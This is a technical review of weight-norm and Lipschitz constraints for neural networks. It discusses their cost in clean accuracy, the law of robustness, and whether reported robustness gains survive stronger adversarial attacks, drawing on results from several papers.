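Combined with adversarial training, the function made little difference against the same attack. Accuracy went from 54.5% to 53.8% in the 18-layer network and from 59.7% to 60.9% in a larger one, with one training run per setting. The function did reduce the convolutions' average norm, measured by the largest row sum, from 17.1 to 4.4 in the adversarially trained 18-layer network, but a product of norms around 4.4 is still far too high for a useful guarantee.

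*Improve Adversarial Robustness via Weight Penalization on Classification Layer* (Xu, Li and Yang, 2020) applies tanh to the features and uses a penalty to spread the last layer's weight vectors as far apart as possible, ideally about 96 degrees between any two for ten classes. The paper reports 94.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 78.4% against 20 steps of projected gradient descent at 8/255, without adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks in its comparison reached at most 58.6% against that attack.

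Such a large gain needs stronger evidence. The four attacks in the main tests all rely on gradients, but almost no gradient gets through tanh when its input is 5, because its slope there is about 0.0002.

### Moving the weights until the outputs are right

Zhao and Kronqvist (2024), in *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*, start from a trained network and a short list of adversarial examples that fool it. They look for the nearest weights, in Euclidean distance, that meet two conditions:

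- on every listed example, the correct score exceeds each other score by at least a small number δ
- the loss on the training data is no higher than before

The adversarial correction problem is a projection of the weights, but the constraint set depends on the network's outputs and does not limit the size of the matrices.

Suppose a two-class network has margin w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and weights (1, 2). The adversarial example (1, −1) has a margin of −1. With a required margin of δ = 0.2, and ignoring the condition on the loss, the nearest weights that correct it are (1.6, 1.4). If x₁ and x₂ then each change by up to 0.1, the margin can fall by 0.3, so some nearby inputs are still misclassified. The correction is guaranteed to hold only if each changes by less than about 0.067.

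Zhao and Kronqvist use these small safe regions to prove that correcting a finite list of examples can be enough. They assume that each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, so every corrected example has a ball around it in which the answer stays correct. A finite number of these balls can cover all permitted versions of every training image that the network originally classified correctly. If the correction problem for that list has an optimal solution, no permitted change to those images can alter the answer. The proof gives each ball a radius of at least δ/L. This bound should be δ/(2L), because the correct score can fall while another rises, but the conclusion still holds.

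The guarantee requires too many examples to be usable. Zhao and Kronqvist suggest δ = 0.00001. If L is 1, each ball has a radius of 0.000005, and covering a budget of 0.1 around a single 784-pixel digit takes more than 10³³⁰⁰ balls. The theorem also does not cover test images.

In practice, Zhao and Kronqvist used 10 to 50 examples and solved the problem only approximately. Their program replaces each condition with a linear approximation, finds the nearest weights that satisfy all the approximations, and tries ten points between the original weights and the new ones. It then adds new approximations and repeats this 20 times. Finally, it chooses the candidate with the best balance between errors on the listed examples and training loss. They give no guarantee that this converges, and the chosen weights may violate both conditions.

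The networks were small, with 40,908 and 162,710 weights in the two for handwritten digits and 174,970 in the one for CIFAR-10. Correcting the larger digit network on 50 examples raised its accuracy against 50 steps of projected gradient descent at a budget of 0.1 from 4.0% to 65.9%, so the correction affected far more images than those 50. Clean accuracy barely changed, from 98.55% to 98.46%. Adding 50 adversarial examples to the ordinary training data instead gave only 5.5% under the same attack.

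On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose at best from 30.5% to 43.9% with 40 examples, but the attack was very weak. It took only three steps, and an ordinary network rarely keeps 30% accuracy at 8/255. One possible reason is that Zhao and Kronqvist normalised the images first. If they applied the budget to the normalised values, the real change was only about 1.6/255. After the correction, the one-step attack left 42.4% accuracy, less than the three-step attack did, which is a warning sign because more steps should normally find more errors.

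The correction took 19 to 30 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, using only a laptop's CPU. Solving for the nearest weights took at most 31% of that time, with 80% of the weights in each layer held fixed to speed it up. Most of the rest was spent evaluating the network, which Zhao and Kronqvist say they could do in parallel.

### Separating the signal from the attack

Bifis and Psarakis, in *OrthoCNN* (2025), try to make a layer remove the attacker's change. They use the null space of the layer's matrix, which is the set of inputs the matrix maps to zero. Any attacked feature vector equals a multiple of the clean one plus a part perpendicular to it. If the perpendicular part lies in the null space, the layer's output is a multiple of its output for the clean vector. If that multiple is positive, normalising the outputs to length 1 makes them the same for the clean and attacked images.

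No layer can do this for every image and still tell the classes apart. Suppose cats have the features (1, 0) and dogs (0, 1). An attack that makes a cat look like a dog adds a component along (0, 1), and a layer that ignored that direction couldn't recognise dogs. Bifis and Psarakis therefore use penalties that push the clean features towards the range and the perpendicular part towards the null space. They add two such layers to a small residual network and train it on adversarial examples generated by projected gradient descent.

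The tests of the network used handwritten digits with a budget of 75/255 and small pictures of clothing with a budget of 8/255. The twelve attacks were the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent (PGD), Carlini–Wagner, two self-tuning versions of PGD, FAB, Square Attack, SPSA, Jitter and three attacks that use momentum. The table gives the network's accuracy, in percent, under some of these attacks.

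| Attack | Digits, adversarial training only | Digits, with constraints | Clothing, adversarial training only | Clothing, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.30 | 99.33 | 90.16 | 90.40 |
| PGD | 95.81 | 96.96 | 81.20 | 83.62 |
| Self-tuning PGD | 92.03 | 98.26 | 82.80 | 88.12 |
| FAB | 94.42 | 98.95 | 82.64 | 90.24 |
| Square Attack | 97.32 | 98.45 | 87.06 | 90.38 |

The constrained network did better against all twelve attacks on both datasets. An attacker can choose the best method, so the fairest comparison uses the most successful attack on each network. By that measure, the constrained network scored 96.8% on digits and 83.6% on clothing, compared with 92.0% and 81.2% for the other network.

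Even these gains are uncertain. Self-tuning PGD is usually stronger than plain PGD, but it did worse against the constrained network on both datasets, and FAB changed almost no answers. The normalisation may be interfering with the gradients. Bifis and Psarakis used the attack library's default settings and didn't design an attack against their own defence, such as one that targets the features the constrained layers are supposed to protect.

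## What does the constraint cost in accuracy on clean data?

The effect on clean accuracy depends mostly on how tight the constraint is. A loose constraint often raises accuracy slightly because it acts as ordinary regularisation, keeping the network from fitting noise in its training data. A constraint tight enough to give a useful robustness guarantee usually lowers accuracy, by several percentage points or more on small images and by almost half in one language model. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable.

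### Loose limits

Gouk and colleagues (2018) trained two image classifiers with and without projection. One was VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, and the other was a 16-layer wide residual network that always used batch normalisation. The table gives clean accuracy in percent, with the limit on each layer's spectral norm.

| Network | CIFAR-10, no limit | CIFAR-10, limit | CIFAR-100, no limit | CIFAR-100, limit |
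|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 88.39 | 88.98 | 56.14 | 57.51 |
| VGG19, dropout | 89.55 | 89.70 | 53.50 | 58.19 |
| VGG19, batch normalisation | 90.45 | 93.25 | 64.17 | 70.19 |
| Wide residual | 95.33 | 95.64 | 78.30 | 78.98 |
| Wide residual, dropout | 95.64 | 95.92 | 78.74 | 79.37 |

The limit raised accuracy in every row, but most of the gains were small. The largest were for VGG19 with batch normalisation, at 2.8 and 6.0 points. It's hard to tell whether another regulariser would have helped as much, because the paper gives no result for VGG19 with both batch normalisation and dropout but no limit. The paper also doesn't report how much these image results vary between training runs.

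Gouk and colleagues chose the limit that gave the best accuracy on held-out images, so each network could have as loose a limit as it needed. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, they used a limit of 4 per layer and found that a limit of 2 made the network underfit. Over 19 layers, a limit of 4 gives a product bound of about 2.7 × 10¹¹, and even a limit of 2 gives about 520,000. At a limit of 4, a margin of 10 guarantees an unchanged prediction only within a Euclidean distance of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The paper includes no attacks, so these results are evidence only about clean accuracy.

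A limit chosen in this way can still reduce accuracy. Gouk and colleagues also trained small fully connected networks on ten datasets of numerical measurements. Limiting the largest row sum, with no other regularisation, significantly improved accuracy on two datasets and significantly reduced it on two others. The largest drop was from 82.3% to 76.4%.

Loose limits probably reduce clean accuracy very little, because much of the growth in a network's weights is unnecessary for classification. Béthune and colleagues trained an unconstrained network on handwritten digits for 25 epochs, and the spectral norm of its weights grew fivefold while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%. Parseval networks gained slightly in clean accuracy on both CIFAR datasets.

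### Tight limits

Newhouse and colleagues trained 1,600 small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 transformers on Shakespeare's text, varying the optimiser and the way of constraining the weights. For each method, they plotted the lowest validation loss found at each Lipschitz bound.

Networks trained with Muon consistently reached lower losses at lower bounds than networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Two CIFAR-10 networks both had a clean accuracy of about 45%, but the bound was 15.2 for the one trained with Muon and the soft cap, and 7,618.8 for the one trained with AdamW and weight decay. These bounds use a rescaled norm and correspond to about 0.87 and 435 in the Euclidean norm, for 3,072 inputs and 10 scores. A network can therefore have a much higher bound than its accuracy requires, although 45% is low for CIFAR-10, where convolutional networks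 exceed 90%.

The small transformers did not obviously perform worse under the constraint either. One with a bound below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline, and another with a bound of about 6 reached 1.20. The baseline was larger and used a different optimiser, and Newhouse and colleagues warn that it may not be well tuned. They also picked their own results from a large sweep, which favours the constrained networks.

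The loss of accuracy became clear in a 145-million-parameter transformer trained on internet text. Token accuracy is how often the model correctly predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. The baseline was a version of GPT-2 that hobbyists and researchers had tuned to train as fast as possible.

| Limit per layer | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Token accuracy | Largest activation |
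|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1, scaling | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8, hard cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 71 |
| 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 8, scaling | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| 16, scaling | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

With a bound of 10, the model lost almost half of the baseline's accuracy. Its validation loss was 5.05 instead of 3.28, so it gave the correct token about a sixth of the probability that the baseline did, on (geometric) average. To match the baseline, Newhouse and colleagues had to raise the bound to 10²⁶⁴ and train on four times as much text.

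The limit on the weights may not account for the whole difference in accuracy. Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the architecture had to change as well. Sums in residual blocks were replaced with weighted averages, attention was scaled differently, and layer normalisation, which keeps activations at a steady size, was removed. The altered model diverged when it was trained without any limit on its weights, so no result separates the new architecture's effect on accuracy from the effect of the limit.

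### What a bound of 10²⁶⁴ means

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is almost certainly far above the model's true sensitivity. Newhouse and colleagues passed 393,000 tokens through the model and found no activation larger than 160, so any two activations differ by at most 320. If the model had stretched the distance between two inputs by a factor of 10²⁶⁴ to produce that difference, the inputs would have been about 3 × 10⁻²⁶² apart. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so any two inputs that the computer can tell apart are much too far apart to approach the bound.

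A model with small activations can still be very sensitive to small changes in its input. For example, sin(1000x) stays between −1 and 1, but its slope reaches 1,000. The model's true Lipschitz constant could therefore be too large for a useful guarantee.

The contrast with the baseline's 148,480 is also less informative than it looks, because the baseline squares the activations in some of its layers, which would turn a value of 385 into about 148,000. Its layer normalisation then rescales large values. The constrained model has neither feature. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that the small activations might allow such models to be trained and run with less precise arithmetic.

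### Can constrained networks represent the right answers?

One explanation for the lost accuracy is that constrained networks cannot represent good classifiers. Béthune and colleagues quote a 2018 paper in which Huster, Chiang and Chadha argued that Lipschitz-based defences "suffer from some representational limitations" that may keep them from performing well on complicated problems.

ReLU networks have the limitation that Anil and colleagues proved, so they cannot represent |x| when each layer's spectral norm is limited to 1. The usual construction, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has weights 1 and −1 in the first layer and 1 and 1 in the second, so both layers have a spectral norm of √2. Dividing each layer by √2 to meet the limit gives |x|/2, which has half the permitted slope.

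Deeper networks have the same problem. To reach a slope of 1, such a network must pass on the whole change in its input at every layer, so every unit that carries part of the change must be on. If the same units are on at two points, they are on everywhere in between, and the network's output follows a straight line between those points. The network therefore cannot have a slope of 1 at one point and −1 at another.

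This may help explain a failure in Gouk and colleagues' experiment with fitting a sine wave that had a fast ripple added. With a limit of 1 per layer, the networks missed even the general shape of the wave, although a sine's slope never exceeds 1. If these networks used ReLU, like others in the paper, they could not have matched the sine, because its slope ranges from 1 to −1. They could still have produced a flattened version of it, so the training process, which Gouk and colleagues blamed, was probably part of the problem too.

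The sorting activations of Anil and colleagues avoid this limitation. For example, a first layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2). Sorting gives (−|x|/√2, |x|/√2), and a second layer with weights −1/√2 and 1/√2 turns this into |x|. Both layers have a spectral norm of 1, and the output has the full slope of −1 below zero and 1 above it. Béthune and colleagues cite a theorem by Anil and colleagues that networks with sorting activations can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 as closely as desired. The theorem's constraints are mainly on the matrices' row sums, not their spectral norms.

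Even the limitation of ReLU networks affects their slopes more than their answers. A classifier that chooses one class when |x| exceeds 1 can use the score |x| − 1 or |x|/2 − 1/2. Both give the same answers, but under the same bound on slope, the second guarantees them only against input changes half as large.

Rescaling also works layer by layer in a ReLU network without batch normalisation, such as the plain VGG19. If each layer has a norm of up to 4, you can divide its weights by 4 and adjust the biases to match, which meets a limit of 1 without changing any predicted class. So if training under the tighter limit gives lower accuracy, the cause is the training, not what the network can represent.

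Béthune and colleagues prove a more general result for two classes. For almost any rule that divides inputs into two classes, they score each input by its distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score never changes faster than the input does, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, and its sign always gives the right class. Its guarantee is also exact, because the score's absolute value is the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

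In one test, a constrained network learned the distances to a snowflake-shaped boundary with many sharp corners. In a second test, another constrained network, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, memorised randomly assigned labels for the CIFAR-100 training images with 99.96% accuracy. Random labels follow no pattern, so the network needed a very irregular boundary to fit them.

These results show that a limit of 1 doesn't prevent a network from fitting its training data, but not that training will find a boundary that also works on new images. The argument also doesn't extend to regression, where the output itself has to be right, so shrinking it would introduce error.

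### The law of robustness

Another argument that the loss of accuracy is inherent concerns the size of the network. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes the law of robustness, a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke. It applies to models that fit n training examples, each consisting of d numbers, more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. Such a model needs far more than n × d parameters to keep its Lipschitz constant below a fixed value as the data grow. The theorem assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, which roughly means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on most inputs.

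For CIFAR-10, n × d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. Béthune and colleagues trained some constrained networks with only 0.4 million parameters. If the theorem applies to such images, networks this small can't fit noisy labels smoothly.

The theorem concerns models whose outputs must match labels such as 1 and −1, so it doesn't contradict Béthune and colleagues. If two images with opposite labels are 0.5 apart, matching both labels requires a slope of at least 4. A classifier only has to get the signs right, which it can do with any slope above zero.

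The two results are connected when every prediction must also withstand an attack. Suppose a two-class network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and gives every training image a score of at least ε for one class and at most −ε for the other, which guarantees its predictions on those images against perturbations smaller than ε. Dividing the scores by ε and clipping them to [−1, 1] gives a function that matches every label exactly and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/ε. The law of robustness applies to this function, so it is more informative about the network size needed for accuracy with a guarantee than about clean accuracy alone.

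More and colleagues also describe a later version by Wu and colleagues, which holds for any bounded data and requires the Lipschitz constant to grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), however large the model is. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so the bound adds almost no restriction for images.

More and colleagues prove that if a model fits noisy labels too closely and has a small enough Lipschitz constant, its loss under attack must be higher on new examples than on its training examples. A bigger network may be able to fit the noise smoothly, but doing so still doesn't help on new data.

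### How the loss sets the trade-off

Béthune and colleagues argue that much of the lost accuracy comes from using the log-loss at its default temperature, τ = 1, where τ multiplies the scores.

Suppose a training set has nine nearly identical photographs of cats and one photograph of a dog that lies at a Euclidean distance of 0.4 from them. The network gives each photograph a single score, positive for a cat and negative for a dog, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The cats' score can then exceed the dog's by at most 0.4, and no change to a photograph smaller than the absolute value of its score can alter its classification.

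At τ = 1, the log-loss is lowest when the cats score about 2.24 and the dog scores about 1.84. The network classifies the dog as a cat, because raising the nine cats' scores reduces the loss by more than correcting the dog would. Its clean accuracy is 90%, and no perturbation smaller than 2.24 can change a cat's classification.

At τ = 50, the loss is lowest when the cats score about 0.22 and the dog about −0.18. All ten answers are right, but none is safe beyond a distance of 0.22. The dog's score crosses zero at τ of about 7, and below that the dog is misclassified.

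With a budget of 0.3, the network trained at τ = 1 has a certified accuracy of 90%, and the one trained at τ = 50 has 0%. With a budget of 0.1, the τ = 50 network has higher clean and certified accuracy, since it protects all ten answers. No classifier could protect both the cats and the dog against a budget above 0.2, because an attacker could then move the dog's photograph or a cat's to the midpoint between them.

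The loss of accuracy is unavoidable only if images of different classes lie closer together than twice the perturbation budget. Béthune and colleagues cite evidence that the classes in CIFAR-10 and MNIST are separable. This suggests that, for small budgets, an accurate and robust classifier exists but training doesn't find it.

In their toy dataset, each class had a large cluster with 90% of its points and a small one with 10%. At low temperatures, the trained network treated the small clusters as noise. They also prove that maximising the average margin, as training does at very low temperatures, can leave an error rate close to 50% even when the classes don't overlap.

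A small network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a well-chosen temperature in its loss, or margin in a different loss. It had no residual blocks, batch normalisation or dropout. Its accuracy was about the same as that of Gouk and colleagues' unregularised VGG19, but well below the 95% of a wide residual network.

The language model with a bound of 10 may have had the same problem. A factor that multiplies its final scores acts as the temperature, and Newhouse and colleagues set it to 8 after trying various values. They acknowledge they had no principled way to choose it and suggest that changing it during training might help.

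### What LiST measured

Chiron and colleagues tested the trade-off directly in LiST, their 2026 paper on calibration. They trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, limiting the Lipschitz constant of the whole network to values from 1 to 128. These limits affect the loss in the same way as τ. The table gives percentages averaged over three training runs. Attacked accuracy is measured under AutoAttack with a Euclidean budget of 0.5. Certified accuracy can be higher because it is for a smaller budget of 36/255, about 0.14.

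| Training method | Clean | Attacked, ε = 0.5 | Certified, ε = 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.95 | 0.28 | None |
| Adversarial training | 86.99 | 61.88 | None |
| Limit 1 | 63.14 | 47.45 | 55.89 |
| Limit 4 | 78.17 | 51.80 | 62.12 |
| Limit 16 | 85.49 | 46.14 | 47.20 |
| Limit 32 | 86.73 | 41.93 | 30.83 |
| Limit 128 | 88.55 | 32.76 | 0.77 |
| LiST | 86.59 | 43.29 | 34.52 |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.93 | 53.04 | 63.06 |

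Raising the limit from 4 to 128 increases clean accuracy by 10 points but lowers accuracy under attack by 19 and almost eliminates certified accuracy, which is the expected trade-off. However, a limit of 1 is worse than a limit of 4 on all three measures, with clean accuracy 15 points lower. The constraint itself can't be the reason, because dividing the limit-4 network's scores by 4 would satisfy the limit of 1 without changing any answer or guarantee. The drop comes from how the loss function affects training, as Béthune and colleagues argued.

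Even with a limit of 128, where the guarantee is nearly worthless, the constrained network is 4.4 points less accurate than the ordinary one. Some of this loss in accuracy may come from the constrained networks' modified architecture rather than from the constraint itself.

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy by about 6 points here, roughly as much as a limit of 32 does. It gives much higher accuracy under attack, 61.9% compared with 41.9%, but no proof of robustness.

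LiST chooses the limit automatically. After each epoch, it finds the number that the scores would have to be divided by to calibrate the network on held-out images, and divides the limit by that number. This tightens the limit if the network is overconfident and loosens it if the network is underconfident. Starting values between 0.01 and 10 all led to nearly the same final limit, about 35.

This gives a well-calibrated network, but the trade-off remains. LiST's results are close to those for a fixed limit of 32. Training with an offset that lowers the correct class's score by 3, and so requires a larger margin, brings them close to those for a limit of 4. Certified accuracy is also unstable. In another comparison in the same paper, a LiST network with almost the same clean accuracy had a certified accuracy of only 25.8%.

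The best-calibrated limit also depends on the amount of data, falling from about 35 with 50,000 training images to about 5 with 1,000. Béthune and colleagues found a related pattern when they trained on between 2% and 100% of CIFAR-10. At low temperatures, accuracy on new images soon came close to training accuracy but then levelled off, while networks trained at high temperatures needed more images to close that gap.

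## Do the gains survive stronger attacks?

Most constrained networks without a proof of robustness have been tested only against weak attacks, so their reported gains are uncertain. When researchers ran the same attack on constrained and adversarially trained networks, adversarial training usually protected more images. Adding a constraint to adversarial training helped in a few tests and made little difference in others.

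### What an adequate test needs

Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on a network's robustness, and a weak attack can greatly overestimate it. A convincing test combines a many-step attack, several loss functions, random restarts, an attack that uses no gradients, and an attack designed for the specific defence.

An attack's steps have to be large enough as well as numerous. Under a maximum-norm limit of ε, the attack can change each pixel by up to ε in either direction, a range of 2ε. Ten steps of ε/10 cover only half that range, so a pixel that starts at one end can't reach the other.

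Restarting an attack from different points matters when the loss around an image has many separate peaks, as in the digit networks that Mosbach and colleagues trained with logit squeezing.

An attack that doesn't use gradients can succeed where the gradient is zero or misleading, but it gets less information from each query, so it can miss many adversarial examples. An attack designed for the specific defence can often remove whatever makes the gradient unusable. For example, if a network passes its scores through tanh, the attacker can drop the tanh and attack the scores before it. Tanh doesn't change which score is highest, so the full network also misclassifies any adversarial example found this way.

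### How the scores can mislead an attack

Most attacks try to raise the log-loss, but large scores can make its gradient round to zero. At a margin of 20 between two classes, 32-bit arithmetic already rounds the correct class's probability to 1, which removes part of the gradient. The rest disappears at a margin of around 100.

Small scores, which are common in constrained networks, can also keep an attack on the log-loss from choosing the change that most reduces the margin. If ten classes all have scores near zero, each has a probability of about 0.1, and the log-loss gives a rise in any of the nine wrong scores the same weight. Suppose an attacker can either raise the closest rival's score by 1 or raise all nine wrong scores by 0.2. The first option increases the loss by about 0.16 and the second by about 0.18, so an attack that maximizes the loss would choose the second, even though it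 reduces the margin by only 0.2 instead of 1.

Attacking the margin directly avoids both problems, because the margin's gradient doesn't shrink or spread out in this way. AutoAttack's second loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that the scale of the scores cancels out.

Several checks can reveal a failing attack:

- Taking more steps should not leave higher accuracy.
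- A larger budget should not leave higher accuracy either, because it permits every change that a smaller one does.
- With an unlimited budget, accuracy should fall to zero, since the attacker could replace the image with one from another class.
- Dividing all the scores by a constant should not change the result.
- An attack without gradients should not beat one with gradients.

In *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2021) used the second check to find a problem in how they ran the One-Pixel attack, which searches for a few pixels to change without using gradients. With settings based on an earlier paper, the attack was weaker when it could change two or three pixels than when it could change only one. They concluded that 75 rounds were too few for the larger search and raised the limit to 1,000.

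A failed check shows that the attack missed adversarial examples, but passing the checks is weaker evidence that it missed none, as the squeezed CIFAR-10 network of Shafahi and colleagues showed.

### A second test of Parseval training

Cisse and colleagues had tested Parseval networks only with the fast gradient sign method and small perturbations. *Laplacian Networks* added a stronger attack, DeepFool. It treats the boundaries between classes as flat near the image, moves the image to the nearest one, and repeats this until the network's answer changes. The total change to the image approximates the smallest Euclidean change that fools the network.

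The paper compared ordinary training, Parseval training, training with a new penalty, and both together. The penalty discourages any layer from greatly changing the distances between images of different classes. Each result came from ten 18-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds.

The combination was the most robust against both attacks. The researchers tested the fast gradient sign method with the perturbation added before normalising the images and again with it added afterwards, and the combination did best both times. The paper presents its results as box plots without listing the numbers. It also confirms that Parseval training slightly raises clean accuracy.

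These networks differed from the originals. The Parseval step used β = 0.01, about 33 times the value Cisse and colleagues used for CIFAR. If the loss pushes a singular value up by 0.001 at every update, the singular value settles at about 1.05 with the larger β, compared with 1.72 with the smaller one. The networks also used fixed mixing weights of one half for sums of two branches, and had batch normalisation before nearly every convolution. The paper mentions no limit on the normalisation layers, so they could have undone some of the constraint.

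DeepFool gives better evidence than a one-step attack, but it relies on gradients and follows a single path from each image. If the gradients are misleading, it can overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Parseval training didn't help against every kind of disturbance. When the researchers randomly switched off 40% of the units after each block, the Parseval networks were less accurate on average than the ordinary ones.

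### Projected polynomial networks

In *Controlling the Complexity and Lipschitz Constant Improves Polynomial Nets*, Zhu, Latorre and colleagues (2022) tested an explicit projection against a many-step attack. Their networks have no activation functions. The simplest kind multiplies the image by each of several matrices, multiplies the resulting vectors entry by entry, and applies a final matrix to get the scores. With four matrices before the final one, the scores are degree-4 polynomials in the pixel values.

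The slope of a polynomial such as x² can grow without limit, but it stays between −2 and 2 while x is between −1 and 1. Zhu and colleagues therefore assume that pixel values lie between −1 and 1. They prove that the Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm is then at most the degree times the product of all the matrices' largest row sums.

They trained each network normally for 50 epochs, then for another 50 epochs in which they projected its weight matrices after every tenth update. The projection moves each row to the nearest point whose absolute weights add up to no more than the limit. The table shows accuracy in percent, first for ordinary training and then for training with projection. The attack budgets are measured in the maximum norm. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and E-MNIST contains handwritten characters.

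| Data and network | Clean | One step, 0.1 | 20 steps, 0.1 | 20 steps, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, degree 4 | 87.3 → 87.3 | 12.9 → 46.4 | 5.6 → 49.6 | 0.2 → 29.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, degree 10 | 88.5 → 88.7 | 16.0 → 44.7 | 1.9 → 47.9 | 0.0 → 30.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 86.4 → 86.4 | 10.8 → 48.2 | 9.4 → 46.6 | 1.8 → 28.9 |
| E-MNIST, degree 4 | 84.3 → 84.3 | 8.9 → 27.6 | 6.2 → 29.5 | 1.2 → 19.1 |
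| E-MNIST, degree 10 | 89.3 → 90.6 | 15.6 → 37.1 | 2.6 → 37.9 | 0.0 → 20.5 |
| E-MNIST, convolutional | 91.5 → 91.6 | 4.3 → 35.4 | 4.0 → 33.8 | 3.2 → 28.1 |

Projection greatly improved accuracy under attack without reducing clean accuracy. Weight decay and a penalty on the slopes of the scores did far worse, with at most 12.2% accuracy against a 20-step attack with a budget of 0.1.

However, four of the six projected networks fail the first check because they were more accurate against the 20-step attack than against the one-step attack at the same budget. The difference is about three points for the two fully connected Fashion-MNIST networks. The ordinary networks show the expected pattern in every row, so the projection seems to have made the 20-step attack less effective.

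Small scores may be part of the reason. When Zhu and colleagues varied the limit on the row sums, attacked accuracy was highest at a limit of around 1. With that limit on every matrix, each score must lie between −1 and 1. If there are ten classes, the network can then give the correct one a probability of at most 45%, so an attack that uses the log-loss always divides some of its effort among several wrong classes.

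The way the attack takes its steps may also be a problem. In the paper's pseudocode for adversarial training, the attack moves along the gradient instead of using only its sign. If the 20-step test did the same, small gradients would have produced small perturbations, while the one-step attack always used the full perturbation budget.

The way the gain varies with the limit fits the theory. For a network of degree 10 with the same limit R on every matrix, the Lipschitz bound is 10 × R¹¹, which is 10 for R = 1, about 20,000 for R = 2 and 10²³ for R = 100. Loose limits changed neither clean accuracy nor accuracy under attack. Tightening them improved both at first, but very tight limits reduced clean accuracy.

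Even at R = 1, the bound alone doesn't explain the robustness of the degree-10 networks, because it protects none of the images that survived the attack. The margin rule for the maximum norm requires a margin above 2 × 10 × 0.1 = 2 to protect an image at a budget of 0.1, but scores between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2.

On CIFAR-10, projection raised the convolutional network's accuracy from 6.0% to 15.1% against a one-step attack at 0.1, and from 0.4% to 11.7% against a 20-step attack at 0.3. Clean accuracy was about 65% in both cases. A classifier that gave the same answer for every image would score 10% against any attack, so even the improved accuracies are of little practical use.

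### Networks with random noise

Eustratiadis and colleagues add random noise to a network's features just before the last layer, so the same image can get different answers on different runs. They aim to limit how much an attack can raise the probability of a wrong answer.

For two classes, let w be the weights of the last layer and Σ the covariance matrix of the noise, which describes how strong the noise is in each direction. The noise then gives the score a standard deviation s = √(wᵀΣw). If an attack can shift the score by at most Δ without the noise, Eustratiadis and colleagues prove that it can raise the probability of an error by at most

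Δ / (s√(2π))

A normal distribution with standard deviation s has a density of at most 1/(s√(2π)), so shifting it by Δ moves at most Δ/(s√(2π)) of its probability across the boundary. The training therefore favors a large s, and the noise grows most in directions that affect the last layer's output.

A model can make many errors under attack even if the attack adds only a few. Suppose the score has a margin of 1 without noise and an attack lowers it by 0.5. With s = 1, the error probability rises from 16% to 31%. With s = 2, it rises from 31% to 40%, so the increase is smaller but the error probability under attack is higher. The method can help only if training also makes the margins large enough to withstand the noise.

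Training could also increase s simply by enlarging w. Eustratiadis and colleagues prevent this either by projecting w and Σ back within norm limits after each update or by penalising large values. The penalty worked better, so they used it for their main results, which are therefore evidence about noise rather than projection.

Attacking a network with random noise requires averaging gradients over many runs, because each run draws new noise and a gradient from one run may work only for that draw. Averaging over 50 runs reduces the random error in the gradient by a factor of about seven. Eustratiadis and colleagues found that their attacks stopped improving at about 40 runs, and used 50.

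They claimed state-of-the-art robustness on four image datasets without adversarial training. They tested the defence with the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent, Carlini–Wagner and One-Pixel attacks, and adapted these attacks to it by averaging the gradients. But projected gradient descent took only ten steps of ε/10, so it could not cross from one edge of the allowed perturbation range to the other.

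The tests also don't show what happens when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of causing an error, ten attempts have an 89% chance of causing at least one.

### Two networks with the same clean accuracy

Accuracy under attack is easier to compare when two networks are equally accurate on clean images. Newhouse and colleagues therefore attacked their two CIFAR-10 networks that had about 45% clean accuracy and Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8.

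Across 2,000 test images, the network with the smaller bound kept higher accuracy as the attack's Euclidean budget grew. Its average probability for the correct class was lower on clean images but fell more slowly under attack, while the other network's dropped abruptly. One would expect this if the smaller bound made the scores change more slowly.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, because the two networks were also trained with different optimisers. Training both with Muon, but only one with the spectral soft cap, would have done so.

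Newhouse and colleagues plot the accuracies as curves, and when they describe the test, they give the size of the perturbations but don't name the attack. They could have checked part of the result without any attack, because a bound of 15.2 corresponds to only about 0.87 in the Euclidean norm. Any image with a margin above 0.62 is therefore provably safe from perturbations of Euclidean size up to 0.5.

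### Do constraints add to adversarial training?

Zhu and colleagues also combined projection with adversarial training. They trained with a one-step attack to save time, then tested the networks against one-step and 20-step attacks. The table gives the percentage accuracy of their degree-10 networks under these attacks.

| Data and attack | Neither | Projection | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
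| Fashion-MNIST, one step, 0.1 | 16.0 | 44.7 | 65.3 | 65.6 |
| E-MNIST, one step, 0.1 | 15.6 | 37.1 | 78.3 | 78.6 |
| E-MNIST, 20 steps, 0.1 | 2.6 | 37.9 | 68.4 | 68.5 |
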